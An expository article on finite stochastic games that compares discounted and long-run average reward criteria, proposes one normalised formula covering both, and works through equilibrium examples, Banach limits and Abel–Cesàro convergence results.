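# Average and discounted reward in repeated stochastic games: one normalised definition, and what each criterion implies for equilibrium

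## What is a stochastic game, and how can an endless stream of rewards be scored?

A stochastic game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose. The game is played in stages, and at each stage it is in one of several states. The players choose actions at the same time, and each receives a reward that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The state, the actions and chance together determine the next state. A choice therefore affects both the current reward and the conditions under which everyone plays later. A standard example is a group of countries that fish the same waters. The state is the size of the fish stock, an action is a quota, and a large catch this year leaves fewer fish to breed.

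Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Play has no last stage, so each player receives an infinite list of rewards, and we must turn that list into a single number to compare strategies. Most of the literature uses one of two scores. The discounted sum adds all the rewards but gives later ones less weight. The long-run average is the mean reward per stage as the number of stages grows.

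### The model

A finite stochastic game has finitely many players and states, and each player has finitely many actions in each state. An action profile a lists one action for each player. For each state s and profile a, the game specifies a stage reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i and a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next stage takes place in each state s′.

Play starts in a known state s₁. At stage t the players see the current state, choose their actions, learn what the others chose and collect their rewards. The next state is then drawn at random. The history at stage t is the record of all states and actions so far, ending with the current state. In the standard model, set out in Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools*, every player knows the whole history. Players may randomise, but the others see only the resulting action, not the probabilities used.

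A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary repeated game, because the players face the same one-shot game at every stage. If there is only one player, the game is a Markov decision process, the basic model of planning under uncertainty. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* points out that a player in a larger game also faces a Markov decision process whenever every other player follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

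### A game with two states

Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, study a game with two players and two states, small enough to write out in full. The players face a prisoner's dilemma in each state. Cooperating (C) lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's payoff by 1.8 in state 1 or 1.3 in state 2. Defecting (D) changes neither payoff.

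| Current state | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Rewards of players 1 and 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 0.8, 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | C, D | −1, 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | D, C | 1.8, −1 | 2 |
| 1 | D, D | 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | C, C | 0.3, 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | C, D | −1, 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | D, C | 1.3, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | D, D | 0, 0 | 1 |

If either player defects in state 1, both move to the poorer state 2 for one stage, then return to state 1 regardless of what they do there. All the transition probabilities here are 0 or 1, which the definition allows. It would still be a stochastic game if the players returned from state 2 only with probability one half.

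If instead play could never leave state 2, whatever the players did, that state would be absorbing. Absorbing states matter a great deal in this theory because they can make the effect of a single action permanent. In the altered game, one defection in state 1 would keep both players out of the better state forever.

### Strategies

A strategy specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for a player after every possible history. The simplest kind is a stationary strategy, in which the action or lottery depends only on the current state. In the game above, each player has only four non-random stationary strategies, such as "cooperate in state 1, defect in state 2". When everyone plays a stationary strategy, the states follow a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one, and the scores are easy to compute.

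A history-dependent strategy may use everything that has happened so far. Even a little memory allows many more strategies. Kleshnina and colleagues count 256 non-random strategies that depend on the current state and both players' last actions. Markov strategies lie between the two kinds, since they depend on the current state and the stage number but not on earlier actions.

### The discounted sum

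Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be one player's rewards. The discounted sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each stage of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. For γ below 1 the sum is always finite, because the stage rewards of a finite game are bounded. Where chance plays a part, players maximise the expected sum.

One reason to discount is that money put aside now earns interest. Thuijsman (1992) explains in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* that a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per stage. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to interest of about 11% per stage, and 0.99 to about 1%. Impatience alone leads to the same formula.

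The formula also describes players who are not impatient but whose game may end after any stage. Suppose play ends after each stage with probability 1 − γ. The players reach stage t with probability γᵗ⁻¹, so their expected total undiscounted reward equals the discounted sum. The expected number of stages is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

This second reading is closer to what Shapley did in 1953. In his model, every choice of actions carried some positive probability of ending the game, and players cared about their total income until then. According to Thuijsman, Shapley's paper mentions discounting only in a remark. The two set-ups coincide when the probability of stopping is the same in every state and for every choice of actions.

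### The long-run average

In *Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities* (1957), Gillette removed the possibility of stopping and scored play by its average reward per stage. Thuijsman, in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, credits Everett with studying undiscounted rewards in the same year, in games where only absorbing states give nonzero rewards.

The average suits players who expect to interact for a very long time but cannot say how long, or whose stages follow each other so quickly that interest between them is negligible. Rewards from any finite number of stages do not affect it. If both players in the two-state game start in state 2 and always cooperate, each receives 0.3 once and 0.8 at every later stage. The average is 0.8, the same as if they had started in state 1. With γ = 0.9, the poor start lowers the discounted sum from 8 to 7.5.

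The average reward may never settle down. If a stream alternates between stretches of 1s and stretches of 0s, and each stretch is many times longer than everything before it, the mean of the first T rewards swings forever between values near 1 and values near 0. The usual remedy is to use the lower limit, the largest number such that the running mean eventually stays above every number below it. Thuijsman describes this as a pessimistic view of the player's income. Others use the upper limit, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* does for the first player's payoff.

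The score can even depend on whether one takes the expectation before or after the limit. In an example of Neyman's, a fair coin toss decides which of the ever-longer stretches of stages give a reward of 1 and which give 0. The expected reward is one half at every stage from the second on, so the expected averages converge to one half. But however the coin lands, the running mean keeps returning to values near 0, so the expected lower limit is 0. When all players use stationary strategies, the running mean converges and every version of the definition gives the same score.

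The phrase "repeated stochastic game" often means one endless play of the kind described so far. But in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012) use it to mean an infinite series of rounds, each starting from the same initial state. After every step the round continues with probability γ, and the players maximise their average total reward per round. This second use therefore combines the two scores, with discounting within each round and averaging across rounds.

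### Equilibrium and the minmax level

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in which no player can raise their score by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. This tolerance is necessary because in some games a player can get arbitrarily close to a certain score but has no strategy that reaches it. Munoz de Cote and Littman use approximate equilibria for a computational reason, since writing down an exact equilibrium can require unlimited numerical precision.

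A player's minmax level is the lowest score the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. No equilibrium can give a player less, since that player could then do better by deviating. In general the level depends on the initial state and on how the players score their rewards. In the two-state game it is 0 for every initial state and scoring method, because a player can get at most 0 at each stage against an opponent who always defects, and can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting.

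Mutual defection at every stage is an equilibrium of this game under both scores. Unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who always defects against it gets 1.8 and 1.3 alternately, an average of 1.55, compared with 0.8 from cooperating. Cooperating in state 1 and defecting in state 2 is not an equilibrium either. A player who defects in state 1 gets 1.8, then 0 in the next stage, and can repeat this cycle for an average of 0.9, which is still more than 0.8. The same deviation also raises the player's score at every discount factor.

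A longer memory changes this. Suppose play starts in state 1 and both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect forever. A deviator receives 1.8 once and at most 0 at every later stage. The deviator's average is therefore at most 0, compared with 0.8 from cooperating, so the profile is an equilibrium under the average score. Under discounting, cooperation is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and defection is worth 1.8, so the same profile is an equilibrium only if γ is at least 5/9.

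Punishment can also be temporary. Kleshnina and colleagues examine a rule under which players cooperate in state 1 only if both cooperated at the previous stage, and cooperate in state 2 if both defected at the previous stage. After a single defection in state 1, both players defect for two stages, cooperate once in state 2, and then return to full cooperation. The deviator earns 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3 over those four stages, a total of 2.1, but would have earned 3.2 by continuing to cooperate. Kleshnina and colleagues prove that without discounting this rule is an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that only a mistake could reach, provided that twice the benefit in state 1 minus the benefit in state 2 is at least twice the cost. The condition holds in this example, where the first quantity is 2.3 and twice the cost is 2.

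### Why the raw scores are not comparable

The discounted sum and the average are on different scales. A constant reward of 1 per stage has an average of 1, but its discounted sum is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The sum grows without bound as γ approaches 1, even though the rewards stay the same. Discounted sums with different discount factors are therefore also on different scales.

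For a single fixed γ, this does not change the exact equilibria, because multiplying all of a player's scores by the same positive number preserves their order. It does affect ε-equilibria. A gain of 0.5 in the discounted sum is equivalent to an extra 0.05 per stage when γ is 0.9, but only 0.005 when γ is 0.99, so the same ε is a much stricter requirement for patient players. Thuijsman therefore multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which is the same as dividing it by the total of the weights. A constant reward of 1 then scores 1 at every discount factor.

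## How does dividing by the sum of the weights put both criteria into one formula?

Thuijsman's factor of 1 − γ is no help at γ = 1, where it equals 0 and the sum it multiplies is usually infinite. Dividing by the total of the weights does work there, provided that one divides first and only then lets the number of stages grow. Number the stages from 0, so that r₀ is the first reward and rₜ has weight γᵗ. For any γ in (0,1], a player's utility is

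U = lim E[ (Σ γᵗrₜ) / (Σ γᵗ) ]

Both sums run from t = 0 to T, and the limit is taken as T → ∞. For each T, the fraction is a weighted average of the first T + 1 rewards. E is the expected value over the players' randomisation and the random changes of state.

### The two cases

If γ is below 1, the denominator is a geometric sum equal to (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ), which tends to 1/(1 − γ). The numerator converges too. If no reward is larger than M in size, all the rewards after stage T together add at most Mγᵀ⁺¹/(1 − γ), and this tends to 0. The utility is therefore

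U = (1 − γ) E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

which is the normalised discounted reward.

If γ = 1, every weight is 1 and the denominator is T + 1. The fraction is then the plain mean of the first T + 1 rewards, and the utility is the limit of this mean's expected value, which is the average reward.

*Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games* (Ueda, 2022) defines a single payoff for all discount factors from 0 to 1 inclusive, but writes the discounted and average cases on separate lines. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006), which deals with a single agent, divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights. It allows any weights that never increase and have a finite total. Weights of 1 on the first m stages and 0 afterwards give the m-stage average. Weights of 1 forever have an infinite total, so Hutter's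 definition excludes them. The formula above includes them by computing the ratio up to stage T and then letting T grow.

### A worked example

Suppose stream A gives 10 at the first stage and 1 at every later stage, while stream B gives 1.5 at every stage. The normalised score of A is (1 − γ) × 10 + γ × 1 = 10 − 9γ, and the score of B is 1.5 for every γ.

| γ | Discounted sum of A | Discounted sum of B | Normalised score of A | Normalised score of B |
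|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 15 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 109 | 150 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1.5 |

The ranking reverses where 10 − 9γ = 1.5, at γ = 8.5/9, or about 0.944. Players with a lower γ are less patient and prefer A for its large first payment. At γ = 1, the mean of A's first T + 1 rewards is 1 + 9/(T + 1), which approaches 1 as T grows, so the extra 9 in the first payment doesn't affect the long-run average.

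When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, A's raw sum rises from 19 to 109, even though A becomes less attractive relative to B. A's normalised score falls from 1.9 to 1.09 because the first payment has a smaller share of the total weight.

### What normalising changes

A normalised score is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest stage reward. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) uses this to keep all payoffs between 0 and 1 when stage rewards are in that range.

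If we treat γ as the probability that play continues after each round, the game ends right after round t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, which is the normalised weight of that round. The normalised score is therefore the expected reward in the last round, as McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) note in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*. It also equals the expected total reward divided by the expected number of rounds, which is 19/10 for stream A when γ = 0.9.

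This differs from the expected reward per round. Taking the mean for each possible length of the game and then averaging those means gives stream A a score of about 3.3, because games that stop early have very high means. Neither interpretation extends to γ = 1, where the game has no last round.

Normalising lets one condition cover both criteria without changing the equilibria at any fixed γ below 1. In the two-state game, cooperating until someone defects is an equilibrium in raw sums if 0.8/(1 − γ) ≥ 1.8. In normalised scores, the condition is 0.8 ≥ 1.8(1 − γ). Both give γ ≥ 5/9, but only the second is defined at γ = 1, where it becomes 0.8 ≥ 0 and agrees with the separate calculation for the average reward.

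### Why γ = 1 is still a different kind of score

When γ is below 1, the normalised weights are probabilities on the stages. This fails at γ = 1, where every stage would need the same weight, because equal weights on infinitely many stages add up to either 0 or infinity and so cannot sum to 1. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) concludes that ordinary discount weights cannot represent equal treatment of all periods.

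At γ = 1, the formula avoids the problem for each finite T, where every stage has weight 1/(T + 1). As T grows, this weight tends to 0, and so does the combined weight of any fixed number of stages. With γ below 1, the combined weight of the first k stages tends to 1 − γᵏ instead. In this limit, the first 44 stages have 99% of the weight at γ = 0.9, and the first 459 do at γ = 0.99.

As a result, a small change in strategy can have a large effect on the score. Suppose a single player gets 0 per stage in the starting state and can move at any time to an absorbing state that pays 1 per stage. A player who spends k stages in the starting state scores γᵏ. For γ below 1, this tends to 0 as k grows, which is also the score for never moving. At γ = 1, the score is 1 for every finite k but 0 for never moving.

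Sorin calls the discounted game and the T-stage game the "compact case", in which the payoff depends continuously on the strategies. Two strategies that agree for long enough therefore have nearly the same payoff. The average reward lacks this property, so the usual argument that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum does not apply.

Hutter describes a related problem in which an agent can collect only one reward, worth (k − 1)/k if it acts at stage k. If there are m stages, the best plan is to wait until the last one. As m grows, the best stage to act gets later, and the limit of these optimal plans is never to act, which earns nothing.

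### What to do when the average has no limit

The limit in the formula may not exist at γ = 1, as the previous section showed with an example of ever-longer stretches of 1s and 0s. In Hutter's version of that example, each stretch is twice as long as the one before, so the stream starts with one 1, two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s. The running mean is exactly 1/3 at the end of every stretch of 0s, and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the stretches of 1s.

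The lower limit gives this stream a score of 1/3 and the upper limit gives 2/3. A third possibility is a Banach limit, a rule that assigns a number to every bounded sequence, convergent or not. It is linear, never gives a negative number to a sequence without negative terms, agrees with the ordinary limit where there is one, and gives the same number if one drops the first term. There are many Banach limits, and they give different numbers between 1/3 and 2/3 when applied to the running means of this stream.

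The order of expectation and limit also matters, as in Neyman's coin-toss example. If the coin toss now determines whether the rewards follow the doubling stream or the same stream with the 1s and 0s swapped, the expected reward is 1/2 at every stage.

| Rule at γ = 1 | Doubling stream | Coin toss between the stream and its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the expected running mean | does not exist | 1/2 |
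| Expected value of the lower limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lower limit of the expected running mean | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Upper limit of the expected running mean | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected value of the upper limit | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Banach limit of the running mean | between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the rule | 1/2 |

When rewards are bounded, the expected lower limit of the running mean is at most the lower limit of its expected value, and the expected upper limit is at least the upper limit of its expected value. If the running mean also converges with probability 1, all these rules give the same value.

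The same author may use more than one of them. Ueda's 2022 definition takes the expectation first, as in the formula above. Ueda (2020), in *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies*, takes the limit first and considers only cases where the long-run distribution of actions exists. Ueda (2026), in *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games*, takes the expectation first and uses the lower limit where the limit does not exist. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, use the ordinary limit for stationary strategies, where an assumption about the state process guarantees that it exists. They use the lower limit for learning algorithms, whose behaviour depends on the history.

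The lower limit is simple and cautious, but it is not additive. The doubling stream and its mirror image each score 1/3, yet their sum is a constant reward of 1, which scores 1. As a result, the players' scores in a zero-sum game can fail to add up to 0, even though one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. If player 1 receives the doubling stream and both players use the lower limit, player 1 scores 1/3 and player 2 scores −2/3.

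*New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (2018) avoids this by using the expected lower limit for both players, which player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) sets a stricter test, in which player 1 must do well even by the lower limit and player 2 must keep even the upper limit down.

A Banach limit is additive, but the proofs that one exists rely on a form of the axiom of choice and give no formula for it. The limit corresponds to weights that are only finitely additive. Each stage has weight 0 while all the stages together have weight 1, which is impossible for ordinary probabilities. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* treats Banach limits as a way to treat all periods equally, since rearranging finitely many periods does not change the score.

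However, a Banach limit applied directly to the rewards can give the doubling stream any score from 0 to 1, because the stretches of equal rewards become arbitrarily long. Requiring the score to respect the time value of money rules this out. Under this requirement, a stream whose running total is never below another's cannot have a lower score. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, defines a valuation as a linear score that meets this requirement and gives a constant reward of 1 the score 1.

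*Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (2026) discusses the valuations that Neyman calls patient. These give a score of 1 to any stream whose reward is 0 for finitely many stages and 1 forever after. A discounted score gives such a stream γᵏ, where k is the number of stages with reward 0.

Every patient valuation lies between the lower and upper limits of the running mean. Suppose a stream's running mean eventually stays above some number a. Adding a large enough reward at the first stage then makes its running total at least that of a constant reward of a at every stage. That single addition does not change a patient valuation, so the original stream's value must be at least a. The same argument gives the upper bound. Patient valuations therefore agree with the average reward wherever the average exists, and differ only on streams whose running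 mean does not converge.

### The recursion at γ = 1

A discounted score has a convenient recursive form. Let V be the normalised score from the current stage onwards, r the current expected reward and V′ the score from the next stage onwards. Separating the first reward from the rest gives

V = (1 − γ)r + γE[V′]

The score is therefore a weighted average of the current reward and the expected future score. In the two-state game, if both players always cooperate and γ = 0.9, the equation for state 1 is V₁ = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9V₁, so V₁ = 0.8. The equation for state 2 is V₂ = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75.

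At γ = 1 the recursion becomes V = E[V′], which no longer contains the reward. In the example this leaves V₁ = V₁ and V₂ = V₁. The two states do have the same average, but any number satisfies these equations, whatever the rewards are. For γ below 1 there is only one bounded solution, because each step of the recursion multiplies the difference between two solutions by at most γ, whereas at γ = 1 the difference need not shrink.

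The same thing happens when players choose their actions optimally. In two-player zero-sum games, the recursion is called the Shapley equation. With discounting, it determines the value, which is the payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, notes that the limit of the discounted values still satisfies the equation without discounting. However, the equation then no longer determines the value.

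The standard way to bring the reward back is to use two unknowns. If the average g is the same from every starting state, one looks for a number h(s) for each state s such that

g + h(s) = r + E[h(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The numbers h(s) measure the temporary advantage of starting in one state rather than another. In the example, set h(1) = 0. The equation for state 1 gives g = 0.8, and the equation for state 2 gives h(2) = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. This is also the difference between the raw discounted sums of 7.5 and 8 from the previous section.

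### Other weights that sum to one

Discounting is one way to choose nonnegative stage weights that sum to 1. The T-stage average is another, with weight 1/T on each of the first T stages and 0 on the rest. Ziliotto considers games with arbitrary weights of this kind. The long-run average cannot be written with such weights, because it would need weight 0 on every stage.

Neyman focuses on weights that never increase from one stage to the next and shows how to write them as mixtures of T-stage averages. If the weights are w₁, w₂, …, the T-stage average has a share of T(w_T − w_{T+1}) in the mixture. Under discounting, this share is T(1 − γ)²γᵀ⁻¹. At γ = 0.9, the shares are largest for T = 9 and T = 10, and the mean of T is 19. A player's discounted score is therefore the expected average of the first T rewards when T is random and the shares are its probabilities.

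Weights can also decline more slowly than under discounting. Hutter measures an agent's horizon by the smallest number of further stages that together contain at least half of the remaining weight. With a constant discount factor γ, the horizon stays fixed at 7 stages for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. If stage k, counting from 1, has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon at stage k is k, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

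If weights can increase from one stage to the next, the weighted score may not approximate the average even when each weight is small. Ziliotto gives the example of a process whose rewards alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. However small each weight is, the score is 1 if only the odd stages have weight and 0 if only the even stages do.

### Discount factors and discount rates

In much of the literature on stochastic games, the range (0,1] refers to the discount rate λ = 1 − γ. *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* and Hansen and colleagues both use it this way. λ = 1 corresponds to γ = 0, where only the first reward counts. Players become more patient as λ approaches 0.

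The names and symbols are also unreliable, because their meanings vary between papers. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) calls a λ in (0,1] the "discount factor". In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025), λ is the probability that the game continues, so it corresponds to γ. Ueda writes the discount factor as δ, but in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) it is 1 − δ.

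| Source | Normalised weight of stage t, counting from 0 | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* | λ(1 − λ)ᵗ | γ = 1 − λ |
| *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* | (1 − λ)λᵗ | γ = λ |
| Ueda, below 1 | (1 − δ)δᵗ | γ = δ |
| *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* | δ(1 − δ)ᵗ | γ = 1 − δ |

The safest way to tell the discount factor from the rate is to look at the formula. In a normalised discounted sum, the discount factor is raised to the power t, and the rate multiplies the sum.

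## When does the discounted score approach the average score as patience grows?

The score can be discontinuous at γ = 1, even though the formula in the previous section is defined there. For a fixed stream of bounded rewards, the discounted score tends to the average as γ approaches 1 exactly when the average exists. If the strategies can change with γ, the scores can tend to something other than the average.

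### A fixed stream of rewards

By Neyman's formula in the previous section, a discounted score is a weighted mean of running averages. To derive it, let Aₜ be the mean of the first t + 1 rewards, r₀ to rₜ. Their total is (t + 1)Aₜ, and each reward is the difference between two successive totals:

rₜ = (t + 1)Aₜ − tAₜ₋₁

If we substitute this into the discounted sum, the total (t + 1)Aₜ appears twice, once with weight γᵗ and once with weight −γᵗ⁺¹. Its combined weight is (1 − γ)γᵗ. Multiplying the whole sum by 1 − γ then gives

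(1 − γ) Σ γᵗrₜ = Σ (1 − γ)²(t + 1)γᵗAₜ

The weights on the right are positive and add up to 1.

The first k running averages have a combined weight of 1 − γᵏ(1 + k(1 − γ)), which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The first 100 averages have 99.97% of the weight at γ = 0.9, 27% at γ = 0.99, and 0.5% at γ = 0.999.

Suppose the running average tends to a number a. For any ε > 0, every Aₜ after some stage is within ε of a, and the weight on the earlier averages vanishes as γ tends to 1. The discounted score therefore also tends to a. This is a form of Abel's theorem. Mathematicians call the limit of the running averages the Cesàro limit and the limit of the discounted scores the Abel limit.

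The same argument works when the running average does not converge. It gives a chain of inequalities, in which the limits of the discounted score are taken as γ approaches 1:

lower limit of Aₜ ≤ lower limit of the discounted score ≤ upper limit of the discounted score ≤ upper limit of Aₜ

*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) gives example sequences for every possible combination of equalities and strict inequalities among these four limits.

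The converse of Abel's theorem is harder to prove, but Hardy and Littlewood showed that it holds when the rewards are bounded. In that case, if the discounted score has a limit as γ approaches 1, the running average has the same limit. Results of this kind are called Tauberian theorems, and Khlopin (2016), in *Tauberian theorem for value functions*, credits the continuous-time version to Hardy. Without the bound, the discounted score might converge when the running average does not, because it is a weighted average of the running averages and so is smoother than they are.

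Boundedness matters because it limits how quickly the running average can change. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reward at stage t + 1 can change the mean by at most 1/(t + 1), so a swing of a given size takes more and more stages as t grows. Without a bound, the normalised discounted score can converge when the running average does not. The stream 1, −2, 3, −4, … has a normalised score of (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, but its running average alternates between −1/2 and values that approach 1/2. Finite games have bounded stage rewards, so they never produce such a stream.

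### The doubling stream

The running average of the previous section's doubling stream (one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on) swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so by the Hardy–Littlewood theorem its discounted score cannot converge either. We can check this directly. The normalised score is 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …, and multiplying it by γ gives

F(γ) = γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + γ¹⁶ − …

Since F(γ) + F(γ²) = γ, the only possible limit of F at γ = 1 is 1/2. F(γ) also equals γ − γ² + F(γ⁴), so F(γ) is always larger than F(γ⁴). At γ = 0.995, F is about 0.5009. Taking fourth roots repeatedly from 0.995 gives a sequence of discount factors that approaches 1, and F increases at each step. F therefore does not tend to 1/2, so it has no limit at γ = 1.

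As γ approaches 1, however, the discounted score oscillates only between about 0.497 and 0.503, while the running average covers a range about sixty times as wide. A discounted score that barely changes over many high values of γ is therefore weak evidence that the average exists.

These results apply to games once every player's strategy is fixed, even if the strategies depend on the whole history, because the expected rewards at each stage then form a fixed, bounded stream. The expected discounted score therefore converges if and only if the expected running average does, and to the same limit.

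### Discounting that is not geometric

Hutter studies a different limit for the non-increasing weights from the previous section, in which the weights stay fixed and the agent's current stage k grows. The score at stage k is the weighted sum of the rewards from stage k onwards, divided by the total remaining weight. For bounded rewards, if the long-run average and the limit of this score as k grows both exist, they are equal.

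Either limit can exist without the other. Whether one implies the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows, which Hutter measures as the total weight remaining at stage k divided by the weight of stage k. If this horizon grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted scores converge to the average whenever the average exists. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average exists whenever the discounted scores converge.

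| Weight of stage k | Horizon at stage k | If the average exists, must the scores converge? | If the scores converge, must the average exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1 − γ) | no | yes |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k + 1 | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k ln k | yes | no |

These conditions cannot be weakened. For any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, Hutter constructs a stream of 1s and 0s for which the corresponding implication fails.

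Ordinary discounting has a constant horizon, so it fails the first condition. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 its score alternates between 0.526 and 0.474, depending on whether the next reward is 1 or 0. The difference is larger if the runs keep getting longer, as in one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average is still 1/2, but the runs eventually outlast the horizon, and the score swings between values near 1 and values near 0.

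The doubling stream shows the opposite failure. Its average does not exist, but with weights of 1/(k ln² k) the score at stage k tends to 1/2, because the horizon covers more and more blocks. Playing for a long time therefore does not by itself make a player with a fixed γ below 1 value the future by its average, because γ must also rise.

### Stationary strategies

If all players use stationary strategies, the running average always converges and there is a formula for both scores. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states and r the vector of expected rewards in each state. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability of being in state s′ after t stages if play starts in s. The normalised scores from each starting state are therefore

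(1 − γ)(r + γPr + γ²P²r + …) = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. The average rewards are Qr, where Q is the limit of the mean of the first T powers of P. Each row of Q gives the long-run share of stages spent in each state from one starting state.

Thuijsman credits Blackwell with the result that (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ tends to Q as γ approaches 1. This again follows from Abel's theorem, because the entries in any fixed position of I, P, P², … form a bounded sequence of probabilities. Multiplying by r shows that the discounted scores tend to the average rewards.

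Vrieze uses the simple structure of the long-run matrix to study both criteria in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*. Some states form ergodic classes, sets of states that play never leaves once it enters and in which it keeps returning to every state. The remaining states are transient, and play eventually leaves them for good. All starting states in the same ergodic class have the same average reward. From a transient state, the average reward is the mean of the classes' averages, weighted by the probability of ending up in each class.

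The formula gives the limit but not how close to it a particular γ is. Take a chain with two states that switches state with probability 0.1 at each stage, and pays 1 in the starting state and 0 in the other. After t stages, the probability of being in the starting state is 1/2 + 0.8ᵗ/2. The normalised score is therefore

1/2 + (1 − γ)/(2(1 − 0.8γ))

The discounted score is 0.679 at γ = 0.9 and 0.524 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 0.5 as γ approaches 1. If the switching probability is q instead of 0.1, the 0.8 becomes 1 − 2q.

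| Switching probability q | Score at γ = 0.9 | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.999 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.924 | 0.668 | 0.524 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

When the chain switches ten times less often, 1 − γ has to be about ten times smaller to give the same score. A discount factor of 0.99 is high for the first chain, which stays in a state for 10 stages on average, but low for the third, which stays for 1,000. Whether a discount factor counts as patient therefore depends on how fast the chain mixes, that is, how fast the effect of the starting state wears off.

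The discounted score can also approach the average score when the chain cycles regularly. If q = 1, the chain switches at every stage, so where it started can always be determined from its position. The discounted score is still 0.526 at γ = 0.9, because high and low rewards alternate.

### When strategies change along with γ

No single γ is high enough for every strategy. In the previous section's example, a player who collects N rewards of 0 before moving to an absorbing state that pays 1 per stage has a normalised score of γᴺ but an average of 1. For N = 1,000, the score is 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, 0.37 at γ = 0.999 and 0.90 at γ = 0.9999. The two orders of taking limits give

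- 1 if γ goes to 1 first and N then goes to infinity
- 0 if N goes to infinity first and γ then goes to 1.

In mathematical terms, the convergence is not uniform over strategies.

The same problem arises with stationary strategies. Suppose the player in this example instead leaves the starting state with probability q at each stage. The score is

γq/(1 − γ + γq)

which tends to 1 for any fixed q above 0. But if the player uses q = 1 − γ, the score is γ/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2. Every strategy in this sequence has an average reward of 1, while the strategy it approaches, never leaving, has an average of 0. The limit of the discounted scores equals neither.

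Suppose that, as γ approaches 1, the stationary strategies and their discounted scores converge, and each player gives positive probability to the same actions throughout the sequence. Vrieze proves that the limit of the scores is then a weighted mean of the average rewards of the ergodic classes under the limiting strategies. In the example, the starting state becomes an ergodic class of its own when q reaches 0. Its average reward is 0, the absorbing state's is 1, and each has weight 1/2.

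The scores tend to the average reward of the limiting strategies if the ergodic classes under those strategies are the same as those along the sequence. The same holds in unichain games, where every combination of stationary strategies has exactly one ergodic class and so only one long-run average.

The two criteria can agree on every fixed strategy and still differ when the player optimises, because the best strategy can depend on γ. Suppose a single player chooses a whole number k at the start, then receives k rewards of 0, k rewards of 1, and 0 for ever after. Every choice of k has an average reward of 0. The discounted score is γᵏ − γ²ᵏ, which is largest when γᵏ is close to 1/2, so the best score tends to 1/4 as γ approaches 1. In a problem with T stages, the best k is close to T/2, and the best mean reward tends to 1/2 as T grows.

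*Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020) gives another problem with one decision-maker in which the two limits differ.

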